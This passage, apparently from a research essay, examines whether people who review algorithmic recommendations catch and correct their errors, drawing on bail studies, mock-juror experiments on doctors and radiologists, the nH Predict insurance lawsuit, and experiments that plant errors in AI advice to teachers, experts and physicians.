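| Low/moderate (only the label differs) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases that scored 14, so 6.2 percentage points is a rise of about 40%. Some of that rise may not come from the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and some may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright uses the second row to estimate how common this was. The label had about 80% as much effect before the law as after it (7.9 points against 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Only the remaining fifth of the label's effect could therefore be included in the 6.2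 points. At the moderate/high line, the label's full effect is at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8), a fifth of which is 1.6. The recommendation therefore raised lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%. McKay's article gives 50%, without this adjustment.

The 30–40% range is uncertain because the data from before the law cover less than three months, which makes the earlier gaps imprecise, and because the adjustment assumes that judges consulted the risk level equally often at both lines.

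Albright's other check avoids these assumptions by looking at defendants charged only with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, who made up 7% of cases. A judge can easily see that such a person is low risk, so hearing the risk level for the first time should make little difference. Yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from a base of 66%. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the recommendation did more than inform judges about defendants.

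Albright's study is weaker evidence that judges followed the recommendations because of liability. Albright describes the results as "consistent with" lower liability but does not observe what judges feared. The study rules out new information about defendants, but other explanations remain. Judges may defer to the recommendation because they think elected legislators have the right to decide how much risk the public should accept, or because accepting a default takes less thought than departing from it. Paperwork is an unlikely explanation, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the pretrial officer, such as "flight risk".

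Albright supports the liability explanation with anecdotes from elsewhere. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal after a man given low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". A more direct test would be to check whether judges close to an election responded more strongly than those who had just won one.

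Judges in Kentucky also kept a good deal of independence. A 15-point increase from a base of 31% means they still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. This figure doesn't measure how accurate those overrides were.

### How jurors judge doctors who override

Albright observed that decisions changed and inferred that blame was the reason. Experiments with mock jurors measure blame, but researchers can only infer how it affects doctors.

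Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed unorthodox AI advice would be more exposed to malpractice claims, because the law favours standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this warning in what they believe was the first experiment to do so. In March 2020, about 2,000 US adults read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings indicating less liability.

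Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court itself appoints, while US courts usually leave the verdict to a lay jury. The average ratings were:

| Participants | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected | Nonstandard advice accepted | Nonstandard advice rejected |
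|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Every group rated the doctor lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. In 2020 the difference was 1.90 points, or 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect. In the later experiment it was 0.71 points among US adults, 0.72 among German physicians and 0.51 among German adults. Tacconelli and colleagues present the US result as a replication. The pattern did hold, but the penalty was less than half its 2020 size. Attitudes to AI may have changed in three years, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

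In this story, a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also gives an unusual one, so the difference in scores combines blame for going against the AI with blame for the unusual dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had advised it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it. For the larger, unusual dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. Going against the AI lowered the score by 1.22 points with either dose, while choosing the unusual dose lowered it by 0.68. Among US adults in 2023, the equivalent figures were 0.42 and 0.29. Jurors seem to consider both the dose and whether the doctor followed the AI, and to give somewhat more weight to the latter.

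When the AI recommended nonstandard care, these two kinds of blame worked against each other. A doctor who rejected the advice was defying the AI but giving orthodox treatment. In 2020, participants rated rejection 0.31 standard deviations lower than acceptance. None of the three later groups showed a statistically significant difference. Tacconelli and colleagues call acceptance and rejection equivalent, but their test counted any difference below half a standard deviation as equivalent. The interval for German physicians runs from 0.12 points in favour of rejection to 0.67 points in favour of acceptance, so these physicians, whose opinions carry the most weight in German courts, could still moderately penalise overriding.

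The legal pressure to follow an algorithm is therefore clearest when it recommends what most doctors would do. This can hinder error correction, because standard care is wrong for some patients, and a doctor who has noticed something unusual about one of them is likely to be overriding standard advice.

Both experiments used a single cancer story, without the expert testimony and deliberation of a real trial. In the story, harm has already occurred, but a doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong expects overriding it to make harm less likely. Tobia and colleagues point out that this could outweigh the legal incentive to follow the AI. The first experiment also excluded 693 people who failed comprehension checks, about a third of those who finished. The remaining groups were uneven, with 401 people reading about a doctor who accepted standard advice and 284 reading about one who rejected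 nonstandard advice. Tobia and colleagues report that the results hold when everyone is included.

### Missed brain bleeds

*Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge two cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. In one, the radiologist failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

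The chance of losing the case rose by half, from 50% to 75%. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so this increase directly measures how much worse the mistake looks when the radiologist overrode the AI than when they agreed with it. Suppose a radiologist normally calls a scan clear if the chance of a bleed is 20% or less. If liability were the only concern, making a miss 50% worse would lower that limit to about 14%. This is a real shift, though much smaller than it would be with the *k* = 3 of the earlier examples, where a failed override was four times as bad as an uncorrected error. The true penalty may be larger, because a flag in the patient's record could also make a lawsuit more likely. The experiment can't show this, since all the participants read about a case that was already in court.

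Telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suspects that without it, people think of AI as "magic".

In a study published in March 2026, the same team tested a change in how radiologists work. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of the paper, 282 people read about the missed brain bleed. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist disagreed. In the version where the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the version where the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

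Jurors were thus more forgiving of a radiologist who missed the bleed twice than of one who missed it once. The figure for two readings is close to the 50% and 56% from the earlier experiment, where no flag contradicted the radiologist. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's may therefore remove most of the penalty for overriding it. The double-read version included both extra care and an independent first opinion, so it isn't clear which of them impressed jurors. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether two readings would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

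Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks radiologists already feel this pressure. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Patients then undergo unnecessary tests and the anxiety they cause. This is plausible, but the experiments measured what jurors thought and didn't test how radiologists make decisions under threat of a lawsuit.

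*Artificial intelligence in medicine and the negative outcome penalty paradox* (2025) argues that juries may punish a doctor after a bad outcome whether the doctor accepted or overruled the AI's advice. Bernstein's first experiment gives this some support, since half of the participants sided against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI, only slightly fewer than when there was no AI. But unequal penalties still favor one choice, and in the brain-bleed case they were far from equal. They were much closer for nonstandard cancer treatment, so liability probably gives doctors little reason to prefer either choice there.

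### Pressure from an employer

An employer can discourage staff from overriding an algorithm by judging them on how closely they follow it. This pressure is much more direct than the prospect of a jury's verdict, which a doctor can only guess at. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over nH Predict accuse UnitedHealth of judging staff this way.

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that replaces the US government's standard health coverage for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages members' care after they leave hospital, and uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how much of this care a patient will need. The tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, and projects a length of stay and a discharge date.

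The alleged target of keeping stays within 1% of the projection would allow a deviation of less than five hours on a projected 20-day stay. If the allegation is true, employees had almost no room to act on what they learned about a patient. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) cites reporting by STAT for both the target and the discipline for deviating from it. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, traces the target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023.

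The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in a fall at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care in July 2022, after 19 days, although his physical therapists thought he still needed intensive therapy. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict algorithm decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a tool to help plan care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with it. They can approve coverage but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case and decides.

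On this account, overriding the algorithm is easier than following it under the formal procedure, at least when the override means a longer stay, because a coordinator can approve extra days alone but a denial needs a physician. At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, by contrast, workers need a supervisor's approval to depart from a high risk score. But the formal procedure and the alleged target could both be real. An employee may be allowed to approve a longer stay and still expect a bad performance review for doing it, so the personnel records matter more than the formal procedure.

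On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs some of these records, including performance evaluations and pay records for coordinators and physicians, Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The judge refused their requests for all disciplinary records and for the algorithm's source code. The order also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. As with immigration detention, the cause of the increase is hard to prove. The new contractor and algorithm arrived as part of the same change, so we can't tell from the higher denial rate whether employees trusted the projections, feared the consequences of departing from them or were applying a stricter policy.

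The court may never rule on this question. On February 13, 2025, the judge allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The surviving claims concern breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the central issue is whether the company kept that promise. Evidence of pressure on employees could help show that the physicians' role was a formality, but the plaintiffs could win or lose on other grounds.

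The case is still far from trial. In August 2026 the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with regulators. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) objects that UnitedHealth had known about the claim for overpaid premiums since 2023. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The two sides can gather facts until March 11, 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

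### Why the "90% error rate" is not an error rate

Many accounts of the case repeat the complaint's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this claim on their belief that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. That figure covers only appealed denials, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs estimate that about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that number comes from a study of a different type of insurance, the Affordable Care Act marketplace plans.

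According to Potter, insurers across Medicare Advantage denied 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. If we use 80% and count every reversal as an error, appeals showed that about 10% of all denials were wrong. Nobody knows how many of the 88% that went unchallenged were also wrong, so the error rate among all denials could be anywhere from about 10% to about 98%.

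A reversal is also an imperfect sign of error. The complaint alleges that when an appeal reaches an administrative law judge, UnitedHealth usually gives up or agrees to pay. If so, some patients win without anyone deciding whether the denial was correct. Losing an appeal is likewise weak evidence that the denial was correct. Lokken's family appealed repeatedly and lost, and Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, won one appeal and lost the next within two weeks.

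Even a perfect count of wrong denials would miss the algorithm's errors in approved cases, where it may have projected too long a stay or an employee may have corrected a projection that was too short. Measuring the algorithm's error rate would require a random sample of all its projections, including the ones nobody challenged, and an independent judgment of how much care each patient needed.

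## How often do reviewers correct an algorithm that is wrong?

Nobody can say how often UnitedHealth's staff correct nH Predict, because nobody has an independent record of which projections are wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by deliberately placing mistakes, called seeded errors, in an algorithm's output and counting how many of them the reviewers correct.

An algorithm's error survives review if the reviewer doesn't notice it, or notices it but leaves the decision unchanged. If reviewers notice a share *n* of the errors and correct a share *a* of those they notice, they correct *n* × *a* of all errors. Nurses who notice 90% of false alerts but correct only a third of those correct 30% overall, the same share as nurses who notice 30% and correct every one. Only the first pattern, a low *a*, is direct evidence of compliance bias.

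An error counts as noticed only if the reviewer thinks the recommendation is probably wrong. To measure *a*, researchers have to record what reviewers believe as well as what they decide, but most experiments record only the decision.

### Errors that people believe

People accept many of an AI's errors even when they are free to override it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation. Participants typed their own answers and could ignore the chatbot.

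In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants consulted an AI on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

The 79.8% figure overstates the damage, because people who already knew an answer had less reason to ask the chatbot. Participants without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had one got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The bad advice reduced correct answers by about 14 per 100 puzzles, roughly a third of those people would have got right alone.

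People seem to have missed these errors rather than noticed them and gone along anyway. They had nothing to lose by disagreeing with a chatbot. The third experiment also asked people how confident they were after each answer, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right. If they had been entering answers they privately doubted, they should have been less confident when it was wrong.

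The third experiment also tested a remedy. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out straight after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows what people did when they consulted the chatbot:

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode a wrong answer | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Overrode a right answer | 12.4% | 7.8% |

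With the bonus and feedback, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart. In terms of the earlier model, they had better evidence, since a lower override threshold alone would have made them reject more right answers too. The design doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback. Even with both, people still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

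Time pressure made little difference to how often people followed wrong answers. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 75% for people with no time limit. Those with the time limit solved fewer puzzles overall.

### A mistake in plain sight

Many participants could not have solved those puzzles alone, so it is unsurprising that they missed the chatbot's mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested professionals on an error that was much easier to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. They told some teachers that a human colleague had given the exercise 5 out of 10, and told others that an AI system had. In the harsh version, four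 answers were correct and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers then asked what grade the work deserved.

The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 alone was 3 points off. The averages were:

| Original grade of 5 was | From a human colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
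| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label widened the gap for harsh grades by 0.30 points, which is 22% of the gap under the human label. The raw averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. In a separate test on all the teachers together, the label mattered more when the grade was harsh.

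Even when the suggested 5 was labelled as a colleague's, teachers ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade, although the right and wrong answers were already marked. Most of the uncorrected error therefore had nothing to do with AI. Teachers seem to have started from the suggested grade and adjusted it too little, a habit psychologists call anchoring. Some may also have chosen a middling grade for their own reasons, such as giving partial credit for a wrong answer.

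The teachers deferred to the AI even though, on average, they had reservations about it. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average willingness to let AI grade students was −1.0, and they rated its ethics at −1.3. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this gap between words and behaviour was the most surprising finding. The effect of the AI label appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and the rest are uncertain.

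Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mostly to teachers seeing a harsh AI grader as competent and responsible. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so the ratings may partly be justifications for that grade.

The experiment can't separate the two failures, because nobody asked the teachers whether they thought the 5 was wrong. But the teachers had nothing to lose by changing the grade. They were filling in a survey about an imaginary student, and no head teacher or parent would see the result. The consequences of an override are therefore unlikely to explain the extra deference to the AI. Automation bias fits better, since the label seems to have changed how much weight teachers gave the number.

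### Noticing without revising

An experiment in Taiwan recorded separately whether reviewers believed an AI's scores and whether they acted on them. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes the AI system, which scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten of these qualities without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round they saw each AI score with its rationale, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away. They discarded cases where the right answer was unclear, which left 26 planted errors.

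The experts agreed less with the planted errors than with scores the AI had got about right, with average agreement of 2.73 and 3.85 respectively, also on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% for correct AI scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating.

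That may not be compliance bias. Experts gave their own scores before seeing the AI's, so those who revised nothing may have disagreed with the AI and overridden it by keeping their scores. The revisions support this reading. Only 17% of those made in response to planted errors moved towards the false score, which is about 11 of 312 ratings, or under 4%.

Experts could have left a score alone for other reasons. Revising was optional and took extra effort. Judgments of teaching are also partly a matter of taste, and the experts had agreed only moderately with one another in the first round. An expert could think the AI was wrong and still see no reason to change a 3 to a 4.

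The study provides more evidence on how often reviewers notice errors. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. These detection rates are low for people who had already formed their own opinion of each video and been told, "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy".

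The experts could not detect some errors. The narrator of one biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it. If the AI had made the same mistake, these reviewers could not have corrected it, whatever the rules on overriding.

With a small change, the design would test compliance bias. The AI's score would stand unless the expert changed it, as a projected discharge date does in an insurer's system. An expert who rated their agreement at 1 but left the score unchanged would have noticed the error and failed to correct it.

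### Telling doctors who is responsible

If blame discourages overriding, changing who bears the blame should change what reviewers do. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) reports a trial that recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and analysed the results of 96. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. After diagnosing each case, the physician saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

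The physicians belonged to four groups of 24, which received different statements about how responsibility was divided between doctors and the AI's developers:

| Division of responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59% |
| Doctor fully responsible | 60% |
| Responsibility shared equally | 50% |
| "Dynamic": a reminder of responsibility when doctor and AI disagree | 72% |

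Making doctors fully responsible had no measurable effect on their accuracy. This fits the threshold model, in which equal penalties for following and overriding the algorithm cancel out. There is also no sign that full responsibility made the doctors more careful, which it might have done even if the penalties cancelled out.

The low score under shared responsibility may be due to chance, since the difference from the group with no statement falls just short of statistical significance. The gain from the dynamic reminders is better supported, but the groups are small, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 percentage points.

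Liu and Wu do not report how often ChatGPT was wrong or what doctors did when it was, so the trial can't show either failure. The gain from the reminders may not have come from correcting the AI. The groups were about equally accurate before they saw the advice, and a doctor whose first diagnosis was wrong would usually have reached the right one by accepting ChatGPT's. The reminders may have helped doctors to recognise good advice, to resist bad advice, or both. The number of revisions is a poor guide to their quality, because doctors in the shared and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses more often than the others, yet one of these groups finished with the lowest accuracy and the other with the highest.

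### Reviewers who caught most mistakes

Reviewers do much better in some settings. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies the routine review of default judgment requests at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A company can request a default judgment when it sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant doesn't respond. Court staff must first check that the company's documents meet certain legal requirements, such as that the debt is not too old to sue over. The researchers built an AI assistant that judges whether a case meets each requirement and cites the passages it relied on.

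They then had 66 law students review real cases, some with the assistant and some without. The researchers planted no errors, and identified the assistant's own by comparing its output with the majority verdict of three trained annotators. Students who had the assistant were more accurate than those without it and took about a quarter less time. They relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. A mistake counted as caught only if the student's final answer was right, so in these cases the student had both noticed the mistake and corrected it.

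The assisted students also rejected some correct recommendations. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. If the assisted students corrected more than half of the assistant's 7 errors per 100 checks but finished only about one point ahead of it, they must also have overturned at least two or three of its correct recommendations. Some of these reversals may have been accidental, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied when time ran out.

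The task suited reviewers unusually well. A student could check a claimed payment date by reading the cited line, which is much quicker than searching a file that averages 55 pages. A teacher who sees only a 5 has no cited line to check. The students also had 80 minutes of training, an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys average about four minutes. Even without an algorithm to defer to, the court's reviewers had rejected none of 92 sampled requests for default judgment, although six had defects that should have blocked the judgment.

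*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) also challenges the idea that people defer to machines. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

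This is evidence only that people don't defer more to algorithms than to other people. If they accepted bad advice from both equally often, the experiments would find no automation bias by this measure, but many errors would still go uncorrected. In the Greek results, most of the teachers' error was also present under the human label. An uncorrected error affects a patient or a student much the same whether or not the reviewer would have deferred as much to a colleague.

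The second Dutch experiment also suggests which errors are most likely to go uncorrected. People were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal had made them wary. In that scandal, the Dutch tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to help decide whom to treat as suspicious.

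### Judging first

One proposed remedy is to have reviewers commit to an opinion before they see the algorithm's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, using two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials there confirm or change the system's assessment without first recording their own.

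In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged defendants in three criminal cases. For each case they read seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, and an AI assessment that was wrong. About half saw the assessment before giving their own judgment and the rest saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

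Other studies also found that the order matters. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing an incorrect AI suggestion did better than those who saw it first, although the suggestion influenced both groups. In an experiment by Green and Chen on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested, people were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment.

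Judging first helps reviewers notice errors, because it gives them an independent answer to compare with the algorithm's. But it can weaken the influence of good advice as well as bad. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and its accuracy rate of 68%. They changed only a minority of their predictions. The Taiwanese experts, who also judged first, revised few of their scores when the AI was right. They still benefited from the AI, since their average error on the unaltered scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

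The effect of judging first on compliance bias is less clear. A nurse who has already recorded that a patient does not have sepsis still needs a physician's approval to depart from the protocol. An early opinion could make overriding safer for reviewers who mainly fear blame, as it did for the radiologist whom mock jurors judged more kindly for having read the scan before seeing the AI's flag. It would also leave a record of the reviewer's correct judgment, making it more awkward to follow a wrong recommendation afterwards.

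### Warning reviewers about errors

Warnings take less effort than a second round of judgment, but a general warning does not identify which recommendations are wrong. In the Bayesian calculation, it raises the starting odds of error equally for every case. Reviewers who heed it will override more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, unless it prompts them to examine the evidence more closely.

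The Taiwanese experts had such a warning and still missed more than half of the planted errors by the stricter measure. The study had no unwarned comparison group, so they might have missed more without it. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou argues that "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong" and that people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to slip. Her team is developing training along these lines, but the Greek experiment did not test warnings or training.

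Signals that direct attention to particular cases look more promising. Shaw and Nave's participants learned after every puzzle whether they had just been right, and the physicians in the dynamic group got their reminder only when they and ChatGPT disagreed. But feedback like this is hard to provide in many real jobs. An insurer, for example, may learn that it ended someone's care too early only if the patient appeals.

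### The missing penalty

None of these experiments punished anyone for overriding. The Greek teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity by finishing the survey, whatever grade they gave. The law students received a $100 gift card and dinner. Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers, which rewarded people for overriding the chatbot when it was wrong. The statements that Liu and Wu showed physicians came closest to a real penalty, but no patient could be harmed and no physician could be sued.

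The experiments therefore provide much evidence about *n*, the share of errors that people notice, but very little about *a*, the share of noticed errors that they act on. They show that many errors would get through even if reviewers faced no penalty for overriding the algorithm. They don't show whether fear of blame leads reviewers to let more through.

The results also cannot serve as a lower limit on how many errors survive in real institutions, because a doctor with a real patient has a stronger motive to look for mistakes than someone filling in a survey, and may notice more of them. Fear of blame could still lead doctors to correct fewer errors. Suppose survey volunteers notice 40% of errors and correct all of those, while doctors notice 60% but correct only half of those because they fear blame. The doctors would then correct 30% of all errors, compared with 40% for the volunteers.

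Errors were also unusually common in several experiments. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was set to give wrong answers to about half of the puzzles, and the AI in Agudo's first experiment was wrong in every case. A reviewer whose algorithm errs once in a hundred cases has less reason to check each case and may notice a smaller share of the errors.

A direct test of compliance bias would give reviewers recommendations, some with planted errors, that stand unless the reviewer changes them. After each case, reviewers would say confidentially whether the recommendation was right. The experimenters would discourage overrides for a randomly chosen group, for instance by docking pay for each failed override or requiring a supervisor's signature. If overrides fell but the confidential answers stayed the same, the deterrent would be the cause. If the answers changed too, the deterrent would also be affecting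 how hard reviewers looked or what they let themselves believe.

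## Would more overriding lead to better decisions?

In the experiments with seeded errors, reviewers let many mistakes through, but in several of these experiments they also rejected correct advice. More overriding would therefore not necessarily improve decisions. A burden on overriding deters harmful overrides as well as corrective ones. If most overrides are harmful, that burden improves decisions, and compliance bias is a crude but useful restraint on people who trust their own judgment too much.

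McLaughlin and Spiess prove that penalties never help the public, but they assume that reviewers interpret the evidence correctly, so their proof doesn't resolve this objection. Whether more overriding would lead to better decisions depends on how overrides turn out in practice.

### Bail judges who did worse than their algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A risk tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges could override it for any reason. They released 54% of the people the tool would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released, overriding it in 18% of cases overall.

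A judge may override the tool just to be stricter or more lenient. To separate this from skill, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants. The researchers rank all 100 by the tool's risk score, hypothetically release the 90 with the lowest scores, and compare them with the 90 the judge released. If the judge overrode only out of leniency, both groups contain the same people. If more of the judge's group miss court or face a new arrest, the judge chose worse than the tool.

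Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. Cases were assigned roughly at random among the judges on a given shift, so those judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, which let the researchers observe how most of those defendants behaved when free. The researchers compared defendants' behaviour across judges with different release rates, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate how the whole group would behave.

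At the same release rate, 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, judges' decisions raised misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points, to 15.9% of those released. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the margin of error runs from about 41% to 97%.

The researchers estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have offended or missed court if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they jailed would have done so, a lower rate than among the people they released. The 9% estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be as high as 20%.

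A focus on preventing the most serious crimes, even if more defendants missed court dates, doesn't explain these judges' poor results. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. A concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the results either, because judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller racial disparities in release.

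So the objection looks right for most judges in this city, and discouraging their overrides would probably have improved decisions. Albright's Kentucky study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the same is true there.

However, the city's judges had unusually little information beyond the tool's inputs. They generally made up their minds before the hearing, from a report that listed those inputs. The hearings were video calls that lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked questions. The report included some facts that the tool didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges and any warning from a pretrial officer that the defendant might threaten a witness. Judges who question defendants at length might have more to add.

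The better judges seem to have used these extra facts well. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting money bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants.

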